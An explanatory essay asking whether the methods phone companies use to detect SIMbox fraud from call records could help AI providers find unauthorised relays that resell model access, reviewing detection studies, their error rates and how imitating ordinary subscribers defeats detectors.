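# Detecting resold access to AI models from usage patterns: what telecom SIMbox detection can and cannot teach

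## How SIMboxes and AI access relays work

A SIMbox is a device that holds many SIM cards, receives phone calls over the internet and connects them as local mobile calls. Fraudsters use SIMboxes to bring international calls into a country without paying the local phone company's fee for completing them. An AI access relay is a service that forwards its customers' requests to an AI provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, through accounts the relay controls and without the provider's permission. In both cases, a middleman appears to the company as an ordinary customer and hides the real customers.

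Phone companies look for SIMboxes by searching their own logs for SIM cards whose traffic looks more like a relay's than a person's. AI providers also log what each account does, so the same method might expose AI access relays.

### One international call, by two routes

*Analysis and Detection of SIMbox Fraud in Mobility Networks* (Murynets, Zabarankin and colleagues) explains the fraud with the example of a call from Alice in country A to Bob in country B. Alice pays her operator, which pays a transit carrier, a wholesaler that buys and resells routes between countries, to take the call. Often several carriers pass the call along. The last one delivers it to Bob's operator and pays a termination fee, the price a network charges for completing a call to one of its customers.

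The termination fee is usually higher for a call from abroad than for a local one. In an invented example, Bob's operator charges 20 cents a minute for calls from abroad and 2 cents a minute for local calls. If Alice calls Bob from abroad and they talk for ten minutes, his operator earns $2.00.

Suppose that one carrier in the chain is dishonest. It takes Alice's call and the money for it, but sends the call over the internet to a partner who keeps a SIMbox in Bob's country. The SIMbox dials Bob from one of its SIM cards. Bob's operator handles an ordinary local call and earns 20 cents. The carrier and the owner of the SIMbox share the missing $1.80, less what they spend on SIM cards, equipment and the internet link. Alice has paid the usual price and may notice nothing worse than a delay or a poor line. Bob's operator bears the loss and has no record of an international call, because it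 never received one.

*Battle of Wits* (Kouam, Viana and Tchana, 2024) describes two ways the call can reach Bob. If the SIM card comes from Bob's own operator, that operator collects the price of a local call from the SIM's account. If the card comes from a rival network in the same country, the rival pays Bob's operator the low national termination fee. In that case, Bob's operator has no account to close, because the SIM is registered with the rival.

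SIMbox equipment has three parts. A gateway holds the radio modules that connect to the mobile network, 32 in one commercial model. A SIM bank holds the cards, up to 128 in another product, and can be in a different place from the gateway. A control server sets which card uses which module at any moment. An ordinary phone keeps the same one or two SIM cards for months, whereas a SIMbox owner can use software to change which card is paired with which module.

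Murynets and colleagues, some of whom worked at AT&T, also describe a more elaborate scheme that harms the operator sending the calls abroad rather than the one receiving them. Fraudsters trick a customer, Alice, into revealing her account details and link her account to their own SIM card. A dishonest carrier then diverts cheap wholesale calls bound for a third country to a SIMbox in Alice's country. The SIMbox feeds these calls into her operator's network as though Alice were making them, and the operator sends them abroad over the expensive routes it reserves for retail customers. The foreign network receives its termination fee, but Alice's operator has to cover the bill because it cannot charge her once she reports the theft.

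International calling cards are a legal business that works in much the same way. The caller dials a local number, then enters a code and the number of the person abroad. The card company carries the call, partly over the internet, and it arrives as a cheap local call. No one pays an international termination fee either, but the card company has an agreement with the operators that earns them money.

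### What a phone company records

An operator keeps a log entry, called a call detail record (call record for short), for each call, text or data session. It includes the time and duration, the numbers and countries of both parties, and the cell (the area around one base station) where the phone was, but not what the two people said.

The record also contains the IMSI, which identifies the subscriber's SIM card, and the IMEI, which identifies the handset or modem. For most people, the same IMSI appears with the same IMEI day after day. But when a SIMbox's control server moves cards among modules, many IMSIs can appear with one IMEI.

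On the normal route, Bob's operator would log Alice's call as coming from a foreign number. If the call comes through a SIMbox using one of that operator's own cards, the operator instead logs a local number, a local SIM identity, the device identity of a radio module and the cell nearest to the SIMbox, with nothing that identifies Alice. Any single record looks like an ordinary local call, so a detector has to examine a card's or device's records over days or weeks.

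### One request, through a relay

Software sends requests to an AI model and receives its answers through an application programming interface (API). Providers measure and bill AI use in tokens, which are words or parts of words. They sell access in two main forms. A subscription account is for one person, who pays a flat monthly price and may use the model up to certain limits. An API account is meant for software, and the customer pays by the token. A company that builds a chatbot may use a single API account to serve thousands of its own customers.

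Anthropic does not sell access to its model Claude in China, and signing up requires a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes how people get around this. A programmer in Shanghai, for example, can pay a relay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and change one setting so that their coding software sends its requests to the relay's server instead of Anthropic's. Chinese developers call such a service a "transfer station". Elsewhere it is usually called an API proxy, relay or gateway, according to *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026).

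*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the relay then handles a request. The programmer's software sends the relay the name of a model, the messages, any instructions, the settings, and a list of the tools the model may use. It also sends a key, a long password issued by the relay, which the relay uses to identify whom to charge. The relay chooses an upstream service and forwards the request there using its own credential. The provider checks that credential, runs the model and charges the tokens to the account the credential belongs to. The relay receives the answer, deducts the cost from the programmer's balance and passes the answer on.

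Encryption protects the request between the programmer and the relay, and again between the relay and the AI provider. The relay has to decrypt the request before sending it on, so it can read the text, change it, or send it to a cheaper model without telling the programmer. The programmer usually cannot inspect what the relay forwarded.

The provider's view is also limited. It sees the relay's account and internet address, not the programmer's. Relays tell their customers apart in order to bill them, but they tend not to pass that distinction on to the provider. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, examined five open-source relay programs and found that none of them, by default, tied each customer to a separate provider credential, so a hundred customers can appear to the provider as one. The internet address may not belong to the relay either. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay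 servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, reports that seven of the 26 commercial sponsors of sub2api, the most common relay program, sell residential proxies, which route traffic through the internet connections of private homes.

An AI provider receives the content of each request, whereas call records do not include what was said. The model needs the prompt to answer it, so the provider has the text even when it does not know who wrote it.

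Most relays draw on more than one account. Two people who run relays describe the trade in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), a report in 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek). Tang Ke says that illicit operators register or buy subscription accounts in bulk and gather them into an account pool, over which a relay spreads its traffic. They put a server abroad in front of the pool and sell access to it as though it were a standard API. Mo Li makes money by dividing single accounts among several customers, and says that at the peak one account served several dozen people in a day. Software for all this is free to download. Sub2api, for example, turns subscriptions into API access and handles billing for each user.

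The termination fee has no exact equivalent in the AI relay trade. The closest is the shared subscription, such as Qian's example of a $200 monthly plan that a relay splits among many users, whose tokens would cost far more at API prices. If a relay pays list price for API access, the provider receives full payment but loses the power to decide who uses the model and to trace misuse. Relays also use accounts opened with stolen credit cards, in which case the provider may end up with no payment.

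### Middlemen with permission

An authorised intermediary passes on access to a model with the provider's agreement. Microsoft's Azure cloud sells OpenAI's models in this way. OpenRouter, an aggregator, gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. Qian remarks that a transfer station sounds functionally identical to OpenRouter. Large companies also run gateways for their own staff, to store repeated answers and spend less on tokens.

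To tell the two apart, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, define a "shadow API" as a service that gives indirect access to proprietary models in regions where the provider blocks it, sells that access on its own credentials or credits, and does not disclose its upstream route. For them, other signs of a documented channel include a verifiable company, a business registration, legal terms and proper invoices. They exclude Azure, OpenRouter and any gateway on which people use their own provider keys. The rule is sensible for a researcher who can visit the service's website, but it concerns contracts, credentials and disclosure, not how many requests an account sends or at what hours. As with the calling card, the business is legitimate because of an agreement that does not appear in the traffic.

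### How to score a detector

The kind of detector phone companies use computes numbers, called features, from the records of each account or device, such as calls made per day or SIM cards seen on one modem. It then combines the features and flags the accounts that look suspicious.

A hypothetical provider has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to relays, so the base rate (the share of all accounts that belong to relays) is 1%. A detector flags 80 of the relay accounts and 99 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Its recall (the share of relay accounts it flags) is 80%, and its false positive rate (the share of legitimate accounts it flags) is 1%. Its precision (the share of flagged accounts that belong to relays) is 80 out of 179, or about 45%. More than half of the flagged accounts are therefore legitimate, even though the detector clears 99% of legitimate accounts.

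### The argument from analogy

The case for applying the phone companies' method to AI is an argument from analogy. Six premises support the conclusion that a provider can find relays from the usage records of individual accounts, and that finding them does some good.

1. Reselling forces many people's traffic through accounts built for fewer. A prepaid SIM card is meant for one person, and a SIMbox pushes the calls of many strangers through it. A relay that shares one subscription among dozens of customers does something similar. If a relay could afford a separate account for every customer, and gave each customer one, there would be no crowding to find.

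2. The provider's records show it. The crowding has to leave a trace in something the company logs. For a SIMbox that might be the number of outgoing calls, or the number of SIM cards on a device. An AI provider would have to look at such things as tokens per day, active hours, internet addresses and the number of requests running at once.

3. Legitimate customers rarely look the same. Few private subscribers make calls all day from one spot to people who never call back. The premise carries over only if AI customers with permission, including companies whose software never sleeps, seldom produce the patterns that relays produce.

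4. Hiding the pattern costs the relay more than it gains. The owner of a SIMbox can make each card behave more modestly, but then needs more cards to carry the same number of minutes. A relay can likewise send less traffic through each account and buy more accounts. The premise is that such disguise eats up the profit from reselling.

5. Enough confirmed examples exist to train and check a detector. Someone has to know, from independent evidence, that certain accounts are fraudulent and certain others are not. Phone companies get part of this knowledge from test calls. They ring a number on their own network from abroad, and if the call arrives from a local mobile number, they have caught a SIM card in a SIMbox. An AI provider needs some comparable way of establishing the truth about an account.

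6. Cutting off a detected account hurts the relay. Fraudsters answer the loss of a SIM card by putting in a new one, as Murynets and colleagues observed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the same habit among commercial resellers of Claude, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. What matters is how much an account earns before the provider closes it, compared with the price of the next one and the trouble of switching customers over.

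## Finding SIMboxes in call records

In 2014, Murynets and colleagues published a detector built on the call records of a large American mobile operator. It classifies devices rather than SIM cards, because a radio module keeps its device identity when the fraudster replaces a cancelled card.

### The accounts and the features

The operator's fraud department supplied 500 confirmed examples of fraud, each a device whose accounts it had investigated and cancelled. Each device had used many SIM cards, so the examples covered thousands of SIM identities. The researchers compared them with about 93,000 legitimate accounts, consisting of family plans paid by monthly bill, corporate accounts and network probes, which are devices that place test calls to measure service quality or try out a new phone model.

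To protect customers, Murynets and colleagues replaced phone numbers and SIM identities with codes and kept only the first eight digits of each device identity, which identify the manufacturer and model but not the individual device. They still counted SIM cards per device, so they presumably had another way to tell apart two modems of the same model.

The researchers turned one week of records from 2013 into 48 features for each device. Some features come straight from the record, such as the age of the account and whether the customer is prepaid, billed monthly or corporate. Others are counts and averages, such as the number of outgoing and incoming calls, their average length, and the number of calls abroad and base stations used. Others are ratios, such as international calls to all calls. They counted the SIM cards on each device both for that week and for the 17 months from February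 2012 to June 2013.

Their choice of legitimate accounts made detection easier than it would be on a live network. They chose family plans because those customers rarely commit fraud, and they included no ordinary prepaid customers. If most of the SIMboxes used prepaid cards, the detector may partly have learned to tell prepaid customers from billed ones.

### What gives a SIMbox away

**Many SIM cards on one device.** Most devices on the network used one card or a few over the 17 months. A second-hand phone, for example, might have used two, the seller's and the buyer's. A SIMbox uses many more because its owner rotates and replaces them.

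**Few locations.** Unlike a phone that someone carries around, a SIMbox stays in one place and connects to very few base stations. Even a 3G device that never moves can show up to six locations, because it can be in contact with up to six sectors (the areas that a base station's separate antennas cover), and the sector that handles its calls changes with the radio conditions.

**SIMboxes make far more calls than they receive.** They place calls on behalf of strangers, and hardly anyone has a reason to call them. Murynets and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the imbalance. They report 100 times as many outgoing calls as incoming ones in their introduction, but a thousand times as many in their data analysis. Legitimate customers make and receive about the same number of calls. The few calls a SIMbox receives are also much shorter than those legitimate customers receive.

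**Many international calls** are a sign of only some types of SIMbox fraud. Most of the SIMboxes in the American data fed calls into the network for the operator to carry abroad. A SIMbox that passes off incoming international calls as local ones dials only local numbers, so counting international calls would not reveal it.

### Three classifiers and a weighted vote

The researchers trained three classifiers, all based on decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of tests, such as whether a device used more than nine SIM cards in a week. The result of each test determines which test comes next, until the tree classifies the device.

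In an alternating decision tree, a device can follow several paths at once, gaining or losing points along each. The classifier labels it a SIMbox if the total is positive. The training method, boosting, repeatedly gives more weight to the examples the classifier has so far got wrong.

A functional tree can combine several features in a single test. For example, it might subtract ten times the number of incoming calls from the number of outgoing calls and compare the result with a limit.

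A random forest consists of many decision trees. The training program builds each tree from a random sample of the examples and a random selection of the features. The forest's output is the classification that most of the trees produce.

Each classifier gives a 1 for a SIMbox or a 0 for a legitimate account. The researchers combine the three verdicts into a score:

score = 0.31 × alternating tree + 0.26 × functional tree + 0.43 × random forest

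The detector flags the device if the score is above 0.39. The researchers chose the weights that minimised the squared differences between the scores and the correct labels in the training data. They required the weights to add up to 1, so that three verdicts of "legitimate" give a score of 0 and three of "SIMbox" give a score of 1. They then chose the threshold that produced the fewest errors on the same data.

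In this invented example, a device uses 14 SIM cards and five base stations in one week. It makes 600 calls, 30 of them international, and receives 40. The tests and points below are also invented, and only the weights and the final threshold come from the paper.

- **Alternating tree:** Every device starts at −0.8. This one gains 0.9 for using more than nine SIM cards and 0.4 for using fewer than seven base stations, then loses 0.3 because most of its calls are domestic. The total is +0.2, so the verdict is 1.
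- **Functional tree:** Outgoing calls minus ten times incoming calls is 600 − 400 = 200. The limit is 100, so the verdict is again 1.
- **Random forest:** Of 100 trees, 45 label the device a SIMbox and 55 label it legitimate. The verdict is 0.

The score is 0.31 + 0.26 + 0 = 0.57. This is above 0.39, so the detector flags the device even though the random forest cleared it.

With these weights, the combined classifier flags a device if the forest flags it or if both of the other classifiers do. The forest is enough by itself because its weight, 0.43, is above the threshold. Any threshold from 0.31 up to just below 0.43 would give the same decisions.

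The combination flags every device the forest flags, plus any that the other two classifiers both flag. It can therefore catch SIMboxes that the forest misses, but it cannot produce fewer false alarms. In the test, the forest alone missed 16% of SIMboxes and the combination missed 9%. Both wrongly flagged one legitimate account in 10,000. The functional tree alone missed 7% but wrongly flagged seven times as many legitimate accounts.

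### What an accuracy of 99.95% means

The combined detector classified 99.95% of the test accounts correctly, but almost all of them were legitimate, so labeling every account legitimate would also have given high accuracy.

The researchers used 66% of the accounts for training and 34% for testing. If both sets had the same proportion of SIMboxes, the test set contained about 170 SIMboxes and 31,620 legitimate accounts. A detector that labeled every account legitimate would have been about 99.5% accurate without catching any SIMboxes.

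The detector's false positive rate of 0.0001 means about three false alarms among the 31,620 legitimate accounts. It caught about 155 SIMboxes and missed 15, or 9%. So about 155 of the 158 accounts it flagged were SIMboxes, a precision of about 98%.

This is a strong result, but the false positive rate is based on about three accounts, and a few more errors would have doubled it. The 91% recall also applies only to SIMboxes like those the fraud department had already caught. Any that had escaped its earlier methods were not among the 500, so the test could not show whether the new detector would find them.

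### Network probes and the filter before the classifier

Before running the classifiers on the live network, the researchers counted the SIM cards that each device had used in a week and dropped every device with fewer than ten. They also removed known network probes and corporate accounts. This left 0.02% of active accounts for the classifiers to examine.

The filter's stated purpose was to save computation, since computing every account's features would mean processing hundreds of millions of records. The filter also has a large effect on precision. Suppose an operator has 10 million active devices, of which 500 are SIMboxes. Without the filter, at the error rates from the test, the classifiers would catch 455 SIMboxes but also flag about 1,000 legitimate devices, for a precision of 31%. A filter that keeps 0.02% of devices leaves 2,000. If all 500 SIMboxes are among them, the base rate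 rises from 0.005% to 25% before the classifiers run.

The false positive rate among those 2,000 devices could be very different from 0.0001, because the researchers measured that rate largely on family phones, which the filter removes. The remaining legitimate devices all use at least ten SIM cards a week, so they are the ones most likely to resemble SIMboxes. Murynets and colleagues report that the fraud department confirmed new SIMboxes found this way and that the false positive rate was low, but they give no figure for the rate.

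Network probes are the main legitimate devices that resemble SIMboxes in call records. They make many calls, mostly to different numbers, and some use more SIM cards than a SIMbox does. When the researchers plotted the number of cards per device across the whole network, they found two large spikes of devices with many cards, both of which turned out to be probes. An operator that relied on card counts alone would have flagged its own test equipment and that of foreign operators and phone manufacturers.

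Other features separate probes from SIMboxes. Probes appear in a very large number of locations, partly because several physical devices can share one SIM identity, and they make fewer international calls. The classifiers learned these differences from the probes in the training data, but the researchers still used a list to remove known probes from the live search. An operator can compile such a list only if it knows who runs the devices, and it cannot learn that from call records.

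Both parts of the filter can hide fraud from the classifiers. The classifiers never examine a radio module that uses nine cards or fewer in a week, however suspicious its calls are, and the 9% of SIMboxes missed in the test does not include such cases. The researchers call the cut-off of ten arbitrary. The list of exempt accounts also protects any fraudster who operates through a corporate account.

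After each search, the fraud department investigates the flagged devices, and its findings go into the training data for the next round. This keeps the detector up to date with the SIMboxes it can find, but the training data gains no information about those that the filter or the classifiers miss, because nobody investigates them.

### Detecting SIMboxes without device identities

An important predecessor of the American study, *Detecting SIM Box Fraud Using Neural Network* (Elmi, Ibrahim and Sallehuddin, 2013), classified individual SIM cards with 98.71% accuracy. It used a neural network, a program that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and adjusts the weights during training.

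The same team gave a fuller account in a later paper, *Detecting SIM Box Fraud by Using Support Vector Machine* (Sallehuddin, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2015). It describes 234,324 calls by 6,415 subscribers, a third of whom were fraudulent. All the subscribers were in one cell of one network, so location was useless as a feature. The nine features cover a single day and include total calls, different numbers called, minutes, calls after midnight and calls received.

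The accuracies of 98.71% and 99.95% are not comparable, because calling everyone in this data set legitimate would have scored only 67%. The neural network missed 63 of 2,126 fraudulent subscribers, or 3%, a smaller share than in the American study. However, it flagged 20 of 4,289 legitimate subscribers, or 0.47%, a false positive rate nearly 50 times as high. Among a million legitimate subscribers, that would mean about 4,700 false alarms instead of 100. This network was also the most accurate of 80 with different settings, the least accurate of which scored 56.1%.

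### Shorter observation windows

A detector that needs a week or a month of records gives a SIMbox that long to operate. SIM cards are cheap, so a card may have earned back its cost before the network operator blocks it. Later researchers therefore tried to detect SIMboxes within hours.

Hagos (2018), in *SIM-Box Fraud Detection Using Data Mining Techniques*, used a month of records from ethio telecom, then the only phone company in Ethiopia. The company's fraud managers supplied 5,000 numbers they had blocked, and Hagos added 15,000 others at random from its roughly 24.5 million mobile subscribers. The device identity field was empty in these records, so Hagos could not count SIM cards per device. The 12 features instead include the age of the subscription, the number of text messages, the amount of mobile data used and the average gap between calls. The gap is short for a SIMbox because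 it takes the next call as soon as the last one ends.

Hagos summarised each subscriber's activity over four hours, a day or a month. The longer the window, the more accurate its best classifier was, with 95.99% accuracy on four-hour records, 98.00% on daily records and 99.06% on monthly ones.

For the four-hour window, a random forest flagged 4,150 of 149,984 legitimate records, or 2.8%. Each record covers one subscriber for four hours, so an active customer can be classified six times a day. If the errors were independent, a legitimate customer active in all six windows would have about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm each day. But the same unusual customers are probably flagged repeatedly, which makes the service much worse for them and leaves most people unaffected.

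A detector trained on records covering one length of time can also fail badly on records covering another. Hagos's monthly model scored 33% on four-hour records, far worse than calling everything legitimate. This is probably because most people use only one or two cells, send few messages and receive few calls in four hours. Over a month, such low numbers would suggest a SIMbox.

*Near-Real Time SIM-box Fraud Detection Using Machine Learning* (Tesfaye, 2020) aimed to detect fraud sooner at the same company. The company's existing fraud system worked in fixed four-hour blocks. Tesfaye kept the four-hour window but moved it forward every hour, so each verdict used the latest four hours of records. With a random forest, accuracy rose from 91.4% for fixed blocks to 96.2% for the sliding window, and the share of fraudulent records missed fell from 29% to 13%.

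Some of that gain may come from the test design. Successive windows share three of their four hours, so if one is in the training data and the next is in the test data, the classifier is partly tested on calls it was trained on. Tesfaye also removed about 14% of the records beforehand because they had extreme values. An operator cannot do that on a live network, where the most extreme records may belong to SIMboxes or to its busiest customers.

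### Comparing the studies

The studies used very different proportions of fraud, which makes their accuracy figures hard to compare. *SIM Box Detection Using Machine Learning Techniques* (Dissanayake, 2022), a study from Sri Lanka, notes that SIMboxes account for less than 1% of active numbers at any given time. A detector could therefore exceed 99% accuracy by flagging nothing.

The table below shows what the published error rates would mean if 1% of the accounts or records belonged to SIMboxes. The final column is calculated from those rates, and the researchers did not report it.

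| Study and window | SIMbox share of data | Accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is flagged | False positive rate | SIMboxes missed | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murynets and colleagues, one week | 0.5% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 9% | 99% |
| Sallehuddin and colleagues, one day, neural network | 33% | 98.71% | 67% | 0.47% | 3% | 68% |
| Hagos, four hours | 25% | 95.99% | 75% | 2.8% | 8% | 25% |
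| Tesfaye, fixed four hours | 23% | 91.4% | 77% | 2.5% | 29% | 22% |
| Tesfaye, sliding four hours | 23% | 96.2% | 77% | 1.1% | 13% | 45% |

If 1% of records came from SIMboxes, three out of four records flagged by Hagos's four-hour detector would be legitimate, even though the detector is 96% accurate. The American detector does far better, but it had device identities, a full week of records and legitimate accounts that were easier to tell from SIMboxes. We can't tell from the published figures how much each of these helped.

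The type of classifier does not explain the differences. Sallehuddin and colleagues got their best results from a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups. In Tesfaye's experiments, a support vector machine scored 69%, less than the 77% it would have scored by flagging nothing. Random forests also gave different results on the same company's records. With fixed four-hour windows, Hagos's missed 8% of fraudulent records and Tesfaye's missed 29%.

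The researchers also disagree about which error matters more. Sallehuddin and colleagues consider a missed SIMbox worse than a false alarm, because the operator can investigate a flagged subscriber but will never look at one that the detector clears. Hagos prefers fewer false alarms, because the operator might cut off a legitimate customer. Which error is worse depends on what happens after an alert. A false alarm takes some staff time if a person checks each case first, but a customer loses their phone service if the system blocks numbers automatically.

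More recent studies report higher accuracy with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. *Deep Learning Based SIMBox Fraud Detection using CDR data* (Endalew, 2024) reports 99.7% accuracy on records from Safaricom Ethiopia, a newer competitor of ethio telecom. *Detection of SIM-BOX Fraud Using Deep Learning* (Welay, 2025) reports 99.81% on monthly records from ethio telecom. Estimating how many customers an operator would wrongly flag also requires the error rates and the share of fraud in the data.

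Endalew also argues that each country needs its own model, because prices, habits and internet access affect how people use their phones. If so, even a well-tested detector may need new training data before a phone company in another country can use it.

Dissanayake's detector reflects local conditions in this way. Its features include whether a number has used a cell where SIMboxes operated before, and how many of the people it calls also receive calls from abroad. The second feature is useful because a SIMbox's calls go to people with contacts in other countries, even though each call appears local. Dissanayake reports a macro F1 score of 0.89 on a data set split evenly between SIMboxes and legitimate numbers. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and the macro version averages the scores for the two classes.

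Dissanayake classified SIM numbers rather than devices and considered the American method unusable on current networks. Some ordinary phones have fraudulent device identities, and modern SIMboxes can disguise theirs. Without reliable device identities, an operator can't count the SIM cards on each device, and the filter that removed nearly all legitimate accounts relied on that count.

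## What happens when SIMboxes imitate ordinary subscribers

Besides faking device identities, a modern SIMbox's software can limit the calls each SIM card makes, add text messages and data use, and make a card appear to move around a city. Murynets, Hagos and the other researchers trained their detectors on SIMboxes that operators had already caught, so we can't learn much from their results about SIMboxes that use these functions. In *Battle of Wits*, Kouam and colleagues tested the same kind of detector against such SIMboxes.

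### High accuracy and heavy losses

Kouam and colleagues found 15 SIMbox detection methods published since 2011. Twelve use call records. Nine of those have accuracy figures, seven of which are above 95%. Yet SIMbox fraud costs operators an estimated $3.11 billion a year, and in some developing countries up to 70% of incoming international calls arrive through SIMboxes.

The researchers blame the confirmed examples, which operators get from their own past detection, often from test calls. Some fraudsters deliberately let these calls catch their most obvious SIM cards. The published studies also rarely describe how the SIMboxes in their data behaved, so other operators cannot tell whether the SIMboxes on their networks behave the same way.

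The experiment in *Battle of Wits* is better evidence of how well the detectors work than heavy losses are, because the researchers controlled how the SIMboxes behaved. Losses can be heavy even with good detectors if operators don't use them, or if fraudsters replace blocked cards faster than operators find the replacements.

### A game between fraudster and investigator

Kouam and colleagues describe detection as a zero-sum game between a fraudster and an investigator who works for the operator, so whatever one gains, the other loses. The fraudster chooses how the SIMbox will shape each field of the call record. The investigator chooses how long to observe each card, which features to compute and which classifier to use. Neither knows the other's choices.

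The researchers play out many combinations of strategies and compare the results, rather than solving the game for each player's best strategy. Their scores count the SIM cards detected, not the money earned. A SIMbox that carried no calls would therefore score well for its owner, because it would be very hard to detect, even though it would earn nothing.

The researchers surveyed 94 SIMbox products from 12 manufacturers to find out what functions are available to fraudsters. They read the manuals, 1,212 blog posts and 66 video tutorials, and operated five devices themselves inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals. The functions on sale can be combined into about 345.6 million strategies, but many of these differ only slightly because the total counts every possible combination of options across all fields. The survey did not measure how many fraudsters use these functions.

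### The simulated network

An operator cannot supply confirmed examples of SIMboxes imitating subscribers if it never noticed them, so the researchers wrote FraudZen, a program that simulates a mobile network and produces its call records.

The ordinary subscribers in the simulation are based partly on real data. A major operator provided a month of anonymised records, with about 3 million events from 28,000 customers. The researchers removed 7,000 customers who had been in contact with numbers on other networks, which left 21,000. The records did not include locations, so the researchers simulated each customer's movements between home, work and other places on a map of Helsinki.

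They then added a SIMbox with 50, 100, 150 or 200 SIM cards. The SIMbox received an international call either every two minutes or every seven. Combining these settings with five fraud strategies, four sets of features, observation windows of a day or a week, and four classifiers gave 1,280 scenarios.

Even 200 SIMbox cards make up only 0.9% of the simulated subscribers, a more realistic share than in the Ethiopian studies, where about a quarter of the records were fraudulent. But Kouam and colleagues left device identities out of the experiment, so none of their classifiers could count the SIM cards on each device, as the American detector did.

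### Measuring how well a SIM card blends in

The researchers wanted to measure how well SIMbox cards were disguised, independently of how well any one classifier detected them. They used a clustering program, which groups subscribers with similar features without knowing which are fraudulent. Each SIMbox card then falls into a group that includes legitimate subscribers, a group of only SIMbox cards, or no group because it isn't similar enough to other subscribers.

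The "in-crowd blending" score is the share of SIMbox cards that end up among legitimate subscribers:

blending = cards grouped with legitimate subscribers ÷ all SIMbox cards

Suppose a SIMbox has 200 cards. If 150 of them join groups with legitimate subscribers, 30 form groups of their own and 20 join no group, the score is 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75. A score of 0 means that no card shares a group with legitimate subscribers, and 1 means that every card does.

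Before computing the score, the researchers removed the legitimate subscribers who did not fit any group. The score therefore compares SIMboxes with typical customers and excludes the unusual ones, who are the most likely to cause false alarms.

### Five strategies compared

A SIMbox using the naive strategy passes on calls at any hour, from a fixed place, to anyone, with no attempt at disguise. SIMboxes using the other strategies imitate the traffic, movement or social contacts of ordinary subscribers, or all three.

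Imitating only the social contacts of ordinary subscribers barely helped the SIMbox avoid detection. It limited how many different people each card called and had its cards call one another, but the blending score stayed at zero and the neural network detected nearly every card.

Imitating ordinary subscribers made SIMboxes harder to detect only when they had few cards. The cards kept to daytime hours, stayed below a daily limit on calls, and also sent texts and used data. With more cards, the blending score fell to zero because many cards that stay in the same cell and never move are conspicuous, even if each makes a normal number of calls.

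Imitating movement helped the fraudster more than imitating traffic. When the SIMbox imitated everything at once, the blending score reached 1 in every scenario the researchers report for that case.

Each cell in the table gives a classifier's precision, then its recall, against either the naive strategy or full imitation. The classifiers used one day of records and all the features, and the SIMbox received a call every seven minutes. Gradient-boosted trees are a series of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it.

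| Classifier | 50 naive cards | 200 naive cards | 50 fully imitating cards | 200 fully imitating cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0 / 0 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.82 / 0.97 | 0 / 0 | 0.37 / 0.14 |
| Random forest | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0 / 0 | 0.82 / 0.64 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.92 / 0.96 | 0.94 / 0.99 | 0 / 0 | 0.88 / 0.41 |

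Based on its scores, the neural network would catch 32 of 200 SIM cards that fully imitate ordinary subscribers and wrongly flag about 120 legitimate subscribers. The random forest would catch 128 of the 200 cards and wrongly flag about 28 subscribers. An operator that had compared the two on naive SIMboxes would have preferred the neural network.

The random forest detected 64% of these cards even though their blending score was 1. A card can resemble ordinary subscribers overall and still have one or two unusual features. Kouam and colleagues suggest that forests and boosted trees detect such cards better because they combine rules about single features, whereas a support vector machine classifies the whole pattern at once.

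When 50 cards fully imitated ordinary subscribers, no classifier found any of them. This may be partly because the classifiers had only 50 examples to learn from among 21,050 subscribers. But the same classifiers found at least 94% of 50 naive cards, so the imitation must account for much of the failure.

### How far to trust the simulation

Kouam and colleagues conclude that the published accuracies overestimate what detectors can do. The experiment supports this in the sense that a method can be excellent against naive SIMboxes and nearly useless against others already on sale. It is not evidence that Murynets or Hagos miscounted their errors.

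Some features of the simulation favour the fraudster. The researchers took the settings for the imitation strategies from the legitimate subscribers' records, which a real fraudster would not have. They also used the same mobility model to simulate the movements of the SIMbox and the legitimate subscribers, so the imitated movement is bound to look realistic. The researchers argue that simulated movement does not affect their assessment, but checking this would require location records from real customers.

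Other features also make detection easier. Each scenario contained only one fraud strategy, so the classifiers could learn from correctly labelled examples of the disguise they had to detect. A real operator would have few or no such examples. All the legitimate traffic came from one operator, and the researchers had first removed a quarter of its customers.

Later research has only begun to fill these gaps. Hegde and Shah (2026), in *An Efficient Machine Learning-based Framework for Detection and Prevention of Frauds*, again recommend a random forest. They tested on a fixed set of 101,174 customer records that covers telecom fraud in general, so their results cannot show how fraudsters would respond to the detector.

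Virginia Tech is building a simulated network to study SIM farms, which are large clusters of SIM cards that criminals use to send scam messages and open fake accounts. Its partner, the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, lists "advanced SIM farm evasion strategies" among the project's next steps. According to GSMA's *Scam Bot Detection* (2026), the partners planned to try their detector with a North American operator in 2026. The detector compares SIM cards and uses the signals that devices exchange with the network, so it does not depend on call records alone.

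### Refused calls and extra SIM cards

A SIMbox that fully imitates ordinary subscribers stays silent at night and limits each card's daily calls, so it cannot carry all the calls it receives. In the simulation, it refused most of the international calls diverted to it. The fraudster escaped detection but lost most of the income, and could profit only over a long period.

Kouam and colleagues therefore think fraudsters do better by spreading their calls over more SIM cards. Each card then makes fewer calls, so the classifier has less data on it, but the SIMbox still carries all its traffic.

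In an invented example, a SIMbox receives one call every seven minutes, or about 206 a day, and the fraudster keeps $1.80 from each, or about $370 a day. If full imitation makes the SIMbox refuse 60% of its calls, the fraudster loses about $220 a day. Going from 50 cards to 200, at $2 a card, costs $300 once, plus replacements for any cards the operator blocks. The extra cards pay for themselves within two days. A relay that spreads its customers over more AI accounts makes the same trade-off, but the prices are very different.

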